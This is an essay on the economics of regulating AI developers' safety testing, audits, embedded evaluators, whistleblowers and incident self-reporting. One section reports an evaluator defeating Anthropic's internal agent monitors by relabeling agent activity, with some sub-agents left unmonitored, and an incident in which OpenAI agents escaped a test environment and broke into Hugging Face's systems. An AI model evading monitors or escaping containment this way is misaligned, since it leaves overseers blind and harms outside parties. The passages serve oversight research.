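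A firm required to test can still choose how much to learn. Leitner and Yilmaz (2017) show in *Regulating a Model* why a firm might choose to learn less when the regulator sees more. They study banks, which build the risk models that regulators use to supervise them. In their example, scaled up here to a $100m project, a bank owes $100m and faces four equally likely situations. Its shareholders gain from some bad investments because its creditors bear part of the loss.

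| In $ millions | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Situation 3 | Situation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the project to society | −80 | −20 | −20 | +60 |
| Gain to the bank's shareholders | −17 | +22 | −8 | +60 |

The bank can build a precise model, which identifies the situation, or a coarse one, which shows only whether it is situation 1. The regulator bans the project if there is no model, because the project loses money on average. If the regulator sees everything, the precise model leads to investment only in situation 4, so shareholders get $15m on average. The coarse model leads to investment in situations 2, 3 and 4, so they get $18.5m. The bank therefore builds only the coarse model, and society gets $5m on average instead of $15m.

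If the regulator promised to look only at what the bank chose to show, the bank would build both models and show the coarse one. It would use the precise one privately to avoid situation 3, where its shareholders lose money. Society would then get $10m. But if the bank had only $80m of debt, its shareholders would bear more of the losses, so it would build the precise model even if the regulator saw it. More generally, Leitner and Yilmaz find that full monitoring is best when the bank gains either a great deal or very little from better information. In between, the regulator may do better by monitoring less.

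### How hard developers look

Testers may need better prompts, software tools or many attempts to *elicit* a dangerous capability, or get the model to show it. Suppose the law requires a test that detects a high-risk system with probability *s* and never misjudges a low-risk one. If the regulator approves every system that passes, the developer expects to earn $(100 − 30*s*) million, so it prefers the weakest test that satisfies the law.

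If a high-risk model completes a dangerous task in 1% of attempts, a test of ten attempts has about a 10% chance of revealing this, and a test of 300 has about a 95% chance. The developer expects about $97m if it makes ten attempts and $71m if it makes 300. Either way, it can truthfully say that it tested for the danger.

A narrow set of tests has a similar effect. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) places dangers on a single scale of severity and estimates a system's danger as the highest level that any test detects. The estimate can be too low but never too high. If the tests' sensitivity is *r* per level, the chance of detecting that a system is *d* levels past a danger threshold is 1 − e^(−*rd*). When *r* is 0.5, tests would detect a system one level past the threshold 39% of the time and one four levels past it 86% of the time. A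 developer with no tests above the threshold never detects that a system has passed it.

Developers can also test late. Suppose half the earnings and half the risk come before the test. The developer then expects 50 + 0.7 × 50 = $85m, so delay halves the earnings it expects to lose by testing, but outsiders have already borne half the risk. Bar-Gill and Porat consider a rule that deliberately delays sellers' duty to disclose what they know until after the sale. This encourages more investigation than an immediate duty does, and it can be the best rule when the buyer can still repair the problem, but some of the harm from AI may be impossible to repair.

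Outsiders can rarely tell how thoroughly a company tested its model. Wan and colleagues found that companies often omit their prompts and code, and without these a reader may be unable to distinguish ten attempts from 300. Bova and colleagues' theoretical model shows how thin or late testing would mislead a regulator, but not how common such testing is. A weak test may also be an honest mistake, since nobody knows in advance how much effort it will take to reveal a new capability.

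### Liability for untested systems

Liability can reverse the incentive, because a developer that has to pay for harm wants to know how likely it is. Under full liability, a developer in the running example that does not test expects to pay $97m and keep $3m. If it tests, it withdraws the system when the risk is high and keeps $90m when the risk is low, for an average of $63m. Publishing a bad result costs it nothing more, because it would not deploy that system anyway.

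Full liability also rewards better tests. The figures below leave out the cost of testing.

| Chance that the test detects a high-risk system | Developer's earnings with a disclosure duty only ($m) | Developer's earnings with full liability ($m) | Average value to society ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 100 | 3 | 53 |
| 10% | 97 | 9 | 57.5 |
| 50% | 85 | 33 | 75.5 |
| 100% | 70 | 63 | 98 |

The developer would pay up to $60m for a perfect test, which is more than the $45m the test is worth to society. The $15m difference is the benefit users lose when the developer withdraws a high-risk system.

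A developer with few assets has much less reason to test. With $1bn in assets, it expects to make about $90m if it does not test and $69m if it tests and publishes, so under the duty testing still leaves it $21m worse off. The duty discourages testing unless the developer has more than about $3.3bn to lose.

The form of liability also matters. If courts made developers pay only for dangers they knew about, a developer that had not tested would keep its full $100m. A negligence rule does not change the effect of disclosure duties on testing in Polinsky and Shavell's model, because firms take the required care and so never have to pay. If firms must compensate buyers for all harm, buyers no longer care about the risk, and it makes no difference whether disclosure is compulsory.

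### Approval only after specified tests

A regulator that can refuse deployment can require a particular test first. A developer then earns nothing without the test and expects to earn $70m with it, so it would pay up to $70m for the test. This can lead to too much testing. If the test costs $60m, requiring it gives society $98m − $60m = $38m on average, which is less than society would get from approving untested systems.

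The regulator also has to specify how thoroughly the developer must test, including which dangers to cover, how many attempts to make and when to run the tests. Otherwise a developer could meet the requirement with only ten attempts.

The regulator has to commit to refusing untested systems, because in the example they are worth $53m on average. A regulator that judged each case on its merits would approve them, and developers that expected this would not test. A law that bars untested systems from the market removes the regulator's discretion to approve them.

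A transparency rule could instead fine developers for not testing. If the test itself were free, a fine above $30m would make even a perfect, published test worthwhile. But if ten attempts were enough to avoid the fine, the developer would make ten and expect to earn $97m.

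## Audits, outside evaluators and employees

A developer that knows its system is high-risk can still report that it is low-risk. The regulator can discourage this by checking only some reports and fining developers it catches lying, as long as lying costs developers more on average than it gains them.

### How often a regulator has to check

Let *G* be what a developer gains by passing off a high-risk system as low-risk, *F* the fine for a false report, and *d* the detection probability. Suppose the regulator discovers lies before deployment, so a developer it catches earns nothing and pays the fine. An honest high-risk developer earns nothing either. A lying one expects

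(1 − *d*) × *G* − *d* × *F*,

which is zero or less if *d* is at least *G*/(*G* + *F*).

In the running example, *G* is $100m, so a fine of $100m requires a detection probability of 50%, and a fine of $900m requires 10%. The detection probability is the share of reports that the regulator audits, multiplied by the chance that an audit detects a false one, so the regulator has to audit more reports if its audits miss some false ones.

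| Fine | Detection probability needed | Audit rate if audits spot 60% of false reports | Audit rate if audits spot 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100m | 50% | 83% | No rate is high enough |
| $300m | 25% | 42% | 63% |
| $900m | 10% | 17% | 25% |

At the $100m fine, audits that spot fewer than half of false reports cannot make honesty worthwhile, even if the regulator audits everyone.

The required detection probability also rises if the regulator finds the lie only after the developer has earned its $100m. It must then be at least *G*/*F*, which is 100% for the $100m fine and 11% for the $900m fine. By that point, outsiders have already borne the risk.

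In *Crime and punishment*, Becker (1968) treated the probability of conviction and the size of the punishment as policy choices. A government can partly substitute one for the other, and fines are usually cheaper than inspectors. If an audit costs $5m and detects 60% of false reports, auditing often enough to keep developers honest costs an average of $2.9m per developer at the $100m fine and $0.6m at the $900m fine. Both amounts are small compared with the $45m that honest reports add to the value of the regulator's decisions.

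These figures assume that the regulator audits only "low-risk" reports, because no developer gains by falsely reporting high risk. Robert Townsend used the same logic in 1979 to explain ordinary debt. In his model, known as *costly state verification*, a lender cannot see how well a borrower's business has done but can pay to find out. The borrower owes a fixed amount, and the lender investigates only when the borrower claims to be unable to pay it.

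Townsend also noticed that checking at random could do better than always checking certain reports. In 1989 Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed that random audits are best under quite general conditions, and that the auditor should reward people whose reports turn out to be true. For example, suppose audits are perfect and the fine is $100m. Every developer that claims low risk pays a $20m fee. The regulator audits 40% of them and pays $50m to each one whose claim it confirms. Honest low-risk developers get their fee back on average, but liars never get it back, so auditing 40% is now enough to deter them instead of 50%.

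A regulator may not have enough auditors to reach even that rate. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) studies a decision-maker who can check only some of the people asking for a share of something. The best rule combines targeted random audits with changes to what people receive, so that they gain less by exaggerating. Similarly, a regulator that could audit only 20% of reports and fine liars only $100m would have to reduce the gain from lying to $25m. It could do this by limiting how widely developers may release systems, but the limit would also apply to honest developers.

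### Why fines can't rise without limit

If large fines can replace audits, a regulator could in principle set an enormous fine and check almost nobody. One obstacle is that developers have limited assets, which weakens fines just as it weakens liability. If a developer owns only $25m, the regulator needs an 80% chance of catching it, however large the legal fine. Audits that detect 60% of false reports cannot reach that level.

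Auditors can also wrongly condemn honest developers. Suppose they catch 60% of the false reports they examine but also condemn 5% of the true ones. With a $100m fine and an 83% audit rate, about one honest low-risk developer in 24 would lose its $100m of earnings and pay the $100m fine. With a $900m fine and a 17% audit rate, about one in 120 would lose $1bn in total. The average cost to an honest developer is $8.3m in both cases, but few small companies could survive a $1bn loss. If the regulator raised the fine but kept the audit rate at 83%, the average cost would rise, and honest developers would stop applying once the fine exceeded $2.3bn.

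If the scheme works, no high-risk developer lies, so every developer that fails an audit is innocent. A regulator or court that understands this may be reluctant to collect the fine. Developers that expect this have less reason to be honest.

### The temptation to stop checking

Even when audits are perfect, the regulator may not carry them out. Suppose an audit costs $5m, the fine for lying is $100m, and the regulator announces that it will audit half of all "low-risk" reports. Developers respond by telling the truth. The regulator then knows that an audit would find nothing, so it would rather save the $5m, and developers that foresee this will lie.

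A regulator that can't commit to its announced audit policy has to tolerate some lying. Catching a high-risk system saves society $150m, so a $5m audit is worthwhile only if at least one "low-risk" report in 30 is false. In equilibrium, about 8% of high-risk developers lie, so one "low-risk" report in 30 is false. The regulator audits half of the "low-risk" reports, which leaves high-risk developers indifferent between lying and telling the truth. The average value is about $94.4m, compared with $96.3m if the regulator could commit.

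Raising the fine to $900m does not reduce lying in this case. The regulator responds by auditing only 10% of reports, and 8% of high-risk developers still lie, so the average value stays at $94.4m. If the regulator could commit to its audits in advance, the average value would rise to $97.7m. Larger fines therefore help much more when developers believe the audits will take place.

Developers may find it hard to tell whether a regulator is auditing as it promised. Pollrich (2017), in *Mediated audits*, points out that outsiders can hardly check whether a regulator is following its plan if audits are random, and may be unable to see whether it puts any effort into them. One remedy is to give the job to somebody with different incentives. Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, studies a government that delegates tax audits to a manager whose pay depends on publicly observable totals.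 This can achieve as much as full commitment would, and more than the government could achieve by committing itself to the same totals. A regulator could, for example, reward its head of audits for the number completed, so that the head would still want to audit after the regulator had lost interest.

Organizations may ignore a disclosure rule that carries large fines if the regulator doesn't impose them. American law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post results on a public registry within a year of completion, and allows fines of up to $10,000 a day. In a 2020 study in *The Lancet*, Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre examined 4,209 trials that were due to report. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of the trials and late for another 23%. The regulator had not yet fined anyone, and the researchers attributed the poor compliance to this lack of enforcement.

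Anyone could look at the registry and see which results were missing, so the probability of detection was close to 100%, but the fine that sponsors could expect was close to zero. Many sponsors reported anyway, so reputation, habit or a sense of duty must also matter. Companies complied more often than universities and other non-government sponsors, perhaps because companies need the same regulator to approve their products. A false safety report from an AI developer would be much harder to spot than a missing result in a registry.

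### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

Regulators often leave the checking to private auditors, whom the audited company usually chooses and pays. An auditor that reports bad news may lose the client, and one with a reputation for leniency may gain others. Auditors therefore need an incentive to report honestly as much as companies do.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire auditors to measure their emissions three times a year. The regulator could strike dishonest auditors off its list, and an auditor could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, and a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost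 roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not shop for a lenient one.
2. They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
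3. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit, many of them only just below it. Under the new system, that share was about 80% lower. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement came from the incentives and not just from a different set of auditors.

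Plants with more honest auditors also polluted less. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the four economists' own research network, reports a 28% reduction, mostly at the dirtiest plants. Plants responded partly because the regulator punished violations. In the year before the trial, it had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the plants that later submitted audits. Honest readings would have mattered much less to plants if the regulator had never acted on them.

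The condition for honest developers also applies to auditors. If repeat checks catch 20% of false readings, an auditor reports honestly only if its loss when caught is at least four times its gain when not caught. Random assignment and central payment reduce the gain, because a plant can no longer reward leniency with future business. The accuracy bonus raises the loss. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part would be weaker alone. Without repeat checks, for instance, an auditor could take the higher fee, skip the work and accept a bribe. They introduced the first three changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They do report non-experimental evidence that the bonus had a separate effect.

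The same team also tested more frequent visits by government inspectors, which achieved less. According to the team's grant summary on Grantome, the extra visits improved compliance modestly and at high cost, because inspectors had to visit and threaten many plants to get a few to clean up. In 2015 Gujarat's regulator began using software to assign auditors at random, so that neither its staff nor the auditors could influence who audited which plant.

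AI evaluators can face the same conflict. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluators may have conflicts of interest when developers pay them. Even an unpaid evaluator needs the developer's permission to see unreleased systems, so it may hesitate to publish findings that would lead the developer to refuse access next time. Under Illinois's SB 315, large developers must themselves hire an outside auditor every year.

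AI evaluators also have a harder job than pollution auditors. Two engineers who sample the same outlet will usually get similar readings, so one can check the other, but two teams looking for a dangerous capability may honestly disagree because one of them tried harder. A bonus for matching a second team's results would therefore work best for standard tests, and could discourage evaluators from looking for dangers that nobody else has thought of.

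### Evaluators inside AI companies

Most outside evaluators have tested AI models remotely, through much the same interface that customers use. They can't see how a developer monitors its own AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) or what those agents are allowed to do. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) recommend placing evaluators inside the company, with about the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work.

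Auditors with better access are more likely to detect a false report. Suppose the fine for a false report is $100m. If remote tests detect 40% of the false reports audited, even auditing every report won't deter developers from filing them. If evaluators inside the company detect 80%, auditing 63% of reports is enough.

METR, a non-profit organization that evaluates AI systems, did the first such assessment at Anthropic in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents. The monitors covered only activity labeled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The evaluator could change a single setting to relabel an agent's activity, and the monitors would then ignore it. METR said this flaw would have been "highly non-obvious" to someone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure. METR also found that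 some agents started by other agents were not monitored at all, and Anthropic fixed this in less than 24 hours.

The second assessment followed an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behavior. They had planned to stay two, but returned twice to clarify points and fill gaps in the data. They could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

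These two cases show that outsiders working inside a company can find serious problems, but they are little help in estimating how many problems such evaluators miss. One evaluator examined part of one company's monitoring, and the OpenAI team looked at a single incident that was already public. Charnock and colleagues report that, as far as they know, nobody has yet tried an embedded assessment of the controls on what internal agents can do.

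In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators continuously. He promised them desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its internal risk-assessment teams. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised independent evaluators access like that of employees. The heads of xAI and Microsoft expressed general support. The AI Evaluator Forum endorsed the idea and set minimum conditions for it. It said evaluators should control what their reports say, disclose conflicts of interest, have no significant commercial ties to the developer, and receive no payments that depend on the result.

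Evaluators who stay on site have two advantages over those who visit occasionally. Developers change their internal systems often, so a visitor's findings can soon be out of date. Developers can also time a one-off review to suit themselves, or tidy up before a scheduled one. The Gujarat plants knew when their auditors were coming and could run cleaner that day, whereas the engineers who repeated the readings came unannounced. Nuclear and food inspectors also make surprise visits, but an AI developer may need time to vet visitors and arrange secure access. Evaluators already in the building mostly avoid this problem.

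But evaluators who stay for years may come to sympathize with their hosts or hope to work for them. American banking rules address this risk by making some senior examiners wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Evaluation organizations could also rotate their staff, or have colleagues outside the company review the findings. Each precaution leaves fewer evaluators available, when few people have the expertise to assess the most advanced systems and many of those who do have already worked for a developer. Charnock and colleagues therefore favor disclosing and managing ties to developers over banning them.

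These measures make individual evaluators more independent, but developers still decide whether to let anyone in. In Gujarat, a plant could not refuse its assigned auditor, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI made their promises voluntarily and could withdraw them. A developer with a dangerous secret has the most reason to withdraw such a promise or never make one. Amodei's commitment is some evidence that Anthropic expects its practices to survive scrutiny, but it does not protect the public from a company that prefers not to be examined.

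### Who controls publication

An assessment affects customers, rivals and regulators only if they learn the results. When a developer removes a passage from a report, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is protecting a real secret or hiding an embarrassing finding.

The early assessments left much of this to the developers. At OpenAI, the evaluators could always publish an agreed description of their work and its terms, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The evaluators described how significant the redactions were. METR did not need the companies' approval to publish its broader *Frontier Risk Report*, which included findings from Anthropic, but the report did not mark every place where METR had removed supporting context.

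Amodei has proposed narrower grounds for redaction. The developer could remove material that is commercially sensitive, legally privileged, confidential to a third party or a security risk, but could not remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. Charnock and colleagues recommend similar limits, and detailed reports at least every quarter in which evaluators say whether any redaction affects their conclusions. Bad news about safety is usually commercially sensitive, so the effect of these limits depends heavily on who decides what falls into that category.

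A review agreement could include an exit clause that lets the developer block the findings but not the announcement that a review took place. If readers assumed that blocked findings were bad, unraveling would push all but the worst developers to publish anyway. Readers who took the announcement as a sign of safety would be misled.

Outside researchers who find flaws without an invitation often have less freedom. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes programs in which OpenAI and Anthropic pay researchers to find ways around the safeguards meant to stop their models from helping with biological, chemical and other weapons. Participants sign agreements not to publish their findings without permission, and Anthropic's agreement covers even flaws it has fixed. The companies also grade the severity of each finding, often by unpublished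 criteria, although they have an interest in playing it down. Both authors work in this field and want different rules, so their account is partisan. They do credit Anthropic with a more open program for flaws related to cyberattacks, which requires no such agreement and lets researchers publish once they have agreed on the timing with the company.

Evaluators may also find a problem so serious that publishing it would be too slow or too dangerous. METR's public report on its Anthropic pilot describes no formal procedure for cases where the company refuses to fix a problem. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators go first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body, and in exceptional cases to the government. Developers may be less willing to host evaluators who can report them to the authorities. A developer that expects to fix what evaluators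 find has little reason to fear being reported, so the developers this deters are more likely to be the ones that need outside scrutiny.

Written findings also create a legal risk. An American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. If victims could obtain an embedded evaluator's notes in the same way, a developer might prefer that nobody wrote them. The risk would then discourage assessments, just as disclosure duties discourage testing.

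### Employees who report their employer

Employees usually learn of a problem before any auditor does. They may know which tests the company left out of its report or how many attempts it made, and they don't need the company's permission to look.

A small chance that an employee will speak up can make up for weak audits. Suppose audits spot 40% of false reports and the fine is $100m. Auditing everyone then gives a 40% chance of detection, which is too low to deter lying. Adding an independent 17% chance that an employee exposes the lie raises the total to 50%, which makes honesty worthwhile. Twenty employees who each had a 1% chance of reporting would be enough if they decided independently. In practice, colleagues share the same fears and loyalties, so the combined chance may be lower. A developer can also reduce it by letting fewer employees know.

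*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines what leads people to report wrongdoing and what happens to them afterwards. Its 30 cases were drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, and they date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organization they reported, and most of these were executives or mid-level employees. Half first raised the matter internally, but at least 83% eventually reported it outside the organization.

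At least 87% seemed to act partly for moral reasons, and at least 27% had some financial motive. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation (the sources were unclear in some cases). About half damaged their careers, and at least four received death threats.

Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample has serious limits. It contains only famous cases in which somebody reported, so it can't show what share of employees stay silent or prove that any particular factor makes them speak. People also like to describe their motives as noble. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each case. A separate study of whistleblowers in the drug industry also found that moral motives were common.

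They nevertheless recommend paying whistleblowers. Only four people in the sample used a legal process that could have rewarded them, so the small role of money in these cases doesn't show that rewards would fail to attract others. A review of experiments found that rewards make people more likely to report. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties that result from their information.

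Suppose an AI researcher who cares only about money expects reporting to cost her $3m in lost earnings. A reward of 10% of a $100m fine is $10m, so she gains by reporting if she thinks her claim has more than a 30% chance of succeeding. With a $900m fine, a chance of just over 3% would be enough. Larger fines therefore make it more likely that somebody will expose a lie, as well as deterring lying directly. If the law sets a small fine, a percentage of it may not compensate a highly paid researcher, and Beri and Baker suggest a larger share in that case.

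Critics worry that rewards attract false claims. The Commission received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year and gave awards to only 47 whistleblowers. Beri and Baker reply that false claims do little harm to compliance as long as they rarely succeed. If false claims often succeeded, innocent companies would pay fines too, and companies would gain less by obeying the law. For example, if a company had a 50% chance of a fine when guilty and a 30% chance when innocent, honesty would reduce its risk by only 20 percentage points. An office that pays rewards therefore needs enough skilled staff to sort true claims from false ones, and many people think even the Commission has too few.

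Paying employees to report violations may displace their moral motives, though the experimental evidence is mixed. Rewards must also be limited, because if a reward exceeded the fine, a company could break the law, arrange for an employee to report it and share the profit.

Protection from retaliation encourages reporting by reducing what an employee expects to lose. If legal protection cut the researcher's expected loss from $3m to $1m, with the same $10m reward, she would report at a 10% chance of success instead of 30%. Everyone in the sample eventually reported, but fear of retaliation had held back at least 43% of them, and it has presumably kept other people from reporting at all. A law against dismissal may still offer limited protection in a small industry, where other employers can quietly decide not to hire someone who reported.

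Anonymity can protect whistleblowers because a company can't punish someone it can't identify. Only four of the 30 whistleblowers sought it, and two of those were later identified. Beri and Baker attribute the low number mainly to the choice of famous cases and to the stress whistleblowers are under. Some people may also feel safer in public, where retaliation is easier to see. Beri and Baker recommend letting people report anonymously through a lawyer or an online system. Anonymity protects an employee best when many colleagues know the same facts. If only five people have seen a failed test, the company has few suspects.

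## Incident reports and how regulators use them

Employees can expose an incident that their employer has hidden, but the employer can also report it itself. Many laws encourage companies to report their own incidents by reducing the penalty if they do. The reduction must be large enough to make reporting worthwhile, but not so large that developers stop trying to prevent incidents.

### The right discount for a confession

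Suppose a developer's system causes an incident that carries a $50m fine, and the detection probability is 20%. A developer that stays silent expects to pay 0.2 × 50 = $10m, so it will confess if the fine for doing so is $10m or less. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, derived this rule for harmful acts in general. If *d* is the detection probability, *F* the full fine and *r* the fine after a confession, people confess when

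*r* ≤ *d* × *F*.

The best *r* in their model is exactly *d* × *F*. An incident then costs the developer $10m on average whether or not it confesses, so it has as much reason to prevent incidents as before. A smaller fine would also lead the developer to confess, but would give it less reason to prevent incidents.

The regulator saves money because it doesn't have to investigate developers that have confessed. Suppose 30 out of 100 developers have had an incident, and the regulator investigates a fifth of all developers. Each investigation costs $5m and always establishes whether the developer had an incident. Without confessions, the regulator carries out 20 investigations for $100m. If the 30 developers confess, it investigates a fifth of the other 70, which means 14 investigations for $70m. It collects $300m in fines on average either way. The regulator has to keep investigating some of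 the 70, even though they are all innocent, because otherwise the guilty developers would stop confessing.

Confession also makes the penalty more certain, and a cautious company prefers a certain $10m fine to a 20% chance of a $50m one. An early report can limit the damage too, for example by giving the victims of a cyberattack time to respond.

Incidents differ in severity, so a developer might admit a minor one to hide a serious one. Suppose the fine after a confession is $10m for a serious incident and $4m for a minor one. Kaplow and Shavell propose investigating some of those who confess, but a smaller share of those who admit more serious violations. In this case, the regulator would investigate 20% of developers that report nothing, 13% of those that admit a minor incident and none of those that admit a serious one. A developer that passes off a serious incident as minor pays $4m immediately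 and has a 13% chance of paying another $46m. That comes to $10m on average, so it gains nothing by lying.

Self-reporting becomes more valuable when investigations are less accurate. If they miss a quarter of guilty companies, staying silent costs a guilty company only $7.5m on average, so the regulator has to investigate more companies to maintain the same deterrence, and each confession saves it more work. But confessions also create costs, because the regulator has to collect a fine from every company that confesses, instead of only from the fifth it would have caught. In the example, a confession saves the regulator $1m on average, a fifth of the cost of an investigation. That saving would disappear if collecting each fine cost more than $1.25m.

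Sometimes the authorities know that an incident happened but not who caused it, as is common with cyberattacks. One confession then ends the search. Kaplow and Shavell conclude that the discount for confessing should be large when the authorities have little evidence and small when they have a lot, because more evidence makes silence riskier.

Even with a well-designed discount, some companies won't confess. Some don't know they have broken a rule, and others underestimate the fine. A developer that knows it is unusually hard to catch may put its chance of detection at 5%. Its expected fine for staying silent is then only $2.5m, so it won't pay $10m to confess. Kaplow and Shavell also thought the discounts in actual laws were often too small.

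### When confessing ends the product

The fine may be the smaller part of what a developer loses by confessing. Suppose the incident shows that the product is dangerous, and the regulator will withdraw it from the market if it learns what happened. The product would otherwise earn another $100m. A developer that stays silent has a 20% chance of losing the product and paying the $50m fine, so its expected loss is 0.2 × (100 + 50) = $30m. A developer that confesses loses at least $100m, so it stays silent even if the regulator waives the fine.

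More generally, if discovery or confession costs the developer *G* in lost business, it confesses only if *G* + *r* ≤ *d* × (*G* + *F*), which means that

*r* ≤ *d* × *F* − (1 − *d*) × *G*.

When *G* is $100m, the right-hand side is −$70m, so the regulator would have to pay the developer $70m to confess. That would reward companies for releasing dangerous systems. Waiving the fine is enough only if *G* is $12.5m or less. The regulator could instead make silence riskier, but it would have to raise the full fine to $400m or the detection probability to two-thirds. Customers who leave and victims who sue also add to *G*, and the regulator may have no power over either.

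A legal duty to report does not remove the incentive to stay silent. In *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate*, Ni, Zheng and Birge (2026) study competing firms, such as banks, that share warnings about risky customers. A warning may trigger a costly investigation, so firms understate the risk. In a simulation with synthetic money-laundering data, compulsory sharing achieved 56% of the best possible welfare, compared with 54% for no sharing and 87% for a scheme that rewarded firms when their warnings later proved accurate. In the model, voluntary sharing without such rewards can do worse than no sharing when competition is strong, because firms bear the costs of compliance but produce distorted warnings.

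Rewards for accuracy are less promising for AI incidents because a developer that reports one may lose its main product, whereas a bank that issues a warning may lose a customer. Few rewards would be large enough to make up for losing a main product.

### Promises of leniency

The regulator could promise that a developer that confesses can repair its system and keep selling it. If the repair costs $20m, confessing costs $20m plus the fine, compared with $30m for staying silent. The developer will confess if the fine is $10m or less.

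But the regulator may not want to keep this promise. Suppose some danger remains after the repair, so that leaving the system on the market is worth −$10m to society. If the developer stays silent, the outcome is much worse: an unrepaired high-risk system, worth −$150m, has an 80% chance of staying on the market, for an average of −$120m. Once the developer has confessed, however, the regulator can do better by withdrawing the system, which is worth zero. A developer that expects this says nothing, so society loses $120m on average because the regulator cannot commit to accepting a loss of $10m.

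*Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle* (Bester and Strausz, 2001) shows what remains of the revelation principle when a designer dealing with a single participant cannot fully commit. The designer can still use a direct mechanism, and telling the truth is still one of the participant's best choices. But lying may be equally good, and the participant may sometimes lie.

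In the earlier audit example, the 8% of high-risk developers that lied would have done just as well by telling the truth. A regulator in this position has to accept reports that leave it only partly informed.

It may even prefer them. In a follow-up paper, *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and Noisy Communication*, Bester and Strausz (2003) describe an employer and a worker who is equally likely to be more or less productive. Only the worker knows which she is. The employer fixes in advance the wage for each answer she could give about her productivity, but decides how fast she must work only after hearing her answer. Bester and Strausz calculate the payoffs of 28.7 and 27.5 in the table below, and the other payoffs follow from the same assumptions.

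| Arrangement | Employer's average payoff |
|---|---|
| Honest answers, and the employer commits to speeds in advance | 40.1 |
| Honest answers to an intermediary that sometimes passes on the wrong one | 28.7 |
| Direct answers, with less productive workers lying half the time | 27.5 |
| No answers | 27.2 |
| Direct answers that are always honest | 26.3 |

Without commitment, complete honesty is the worst of these arrangements for the employer. Once the employer is certain that a worker is productive, it sets a speed of 20, so she will admit to being productive only for a wage of 67.5. If some workers who claim to be productive are lying, the employer sets a speed of 10, and a productive worker will admit it for a wage of 20.

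Using an intermediary works even better. Workers tell it the truth, but it describes about 20% of the less productive ones to the employer as productive. This gives the employer more freedom in setting wages, because an honest answer only has to be best for workers on average. When workers lie to the employer directly, each answer they give has to be equally good for them.

*Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (Doval and Skreta, 2021) extends this idea to relationships that last many periods. The participant reports truthfully to the mechanism, and the mechanism's rules determine how much the designer learns. For a safety regulator, deciding what it should not be told can therefore be as important as deciding what to ask.

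These results cover a single participant. Evans and Reiche's *Imperfect commitment and the revelation principle* (2008) extends Bester and Strausz's result to several participants when payments are possible and at most one participant has private information. An AI regulator usually deals with several developers that each have private information, so the extension usually doesn't apply.

### Information used against the firm later

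A regulator that deals with the same firms every year may use this year's reports to set next year's rules. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, analyzed a similar practice in central planning, where planners raise targets for firms that perform well, so firms produce less than they could. Regulated companies have a similar reason to hide low costs. *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation* explains that a regulator that learns of them has an incentive to tighten its rules. Fiocco and Strausz (2014) attribute this *ratchet effect* to the regulator's inability to promise that it won't use what it learns against the firm.

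The earlier monitoring example shows how serious this can be. Developers had costs of $20m or $60m, and the regulator paid $40m for a full monitor or $30m for a half monitor. Low-cost developers earned $20m from either option and accepted the full monitor, which revealed that their costs were low.

Suppose the arrangement lasts two years and the regulator can't commit to the second year's payments. If a developer chose the full monitor in the first year, the regulator pays it only $20m in the second, which leaves no profit. A low-cost developer that chose the half monitor in the first year looks like a high-cost one, so the regulator offers it $60m for the full monitor in the second, and it makes a $40m profit. Over the two years, an honest low-cost developer earns $20m and a dishonest one earns $60m.

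The regulator can't get honest answers from everyone in the first year, even by paying more for them. Low-cost developers would choose the full monitor if it paid $80m, but high-cost developers would then choose it too, earn $20m and turn down the second year's offer. The full monitor has to pay at least $50m more than the half monitor to keep low-cost developers honest, but at most $30m more to keep high-cost developers honest. No pair of payments satisfies both conditions. A regulator that could commit would promise the original contracts for both years.

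Incident reports can put developers that disclose more at a disadvantage. If two developers each have ten near misses, but one reports all ten and the other reports only two, the regulator may impose stricter rules on the one that reported more. The more weight a regulator gives each report, the more selective developers may become about what they report.

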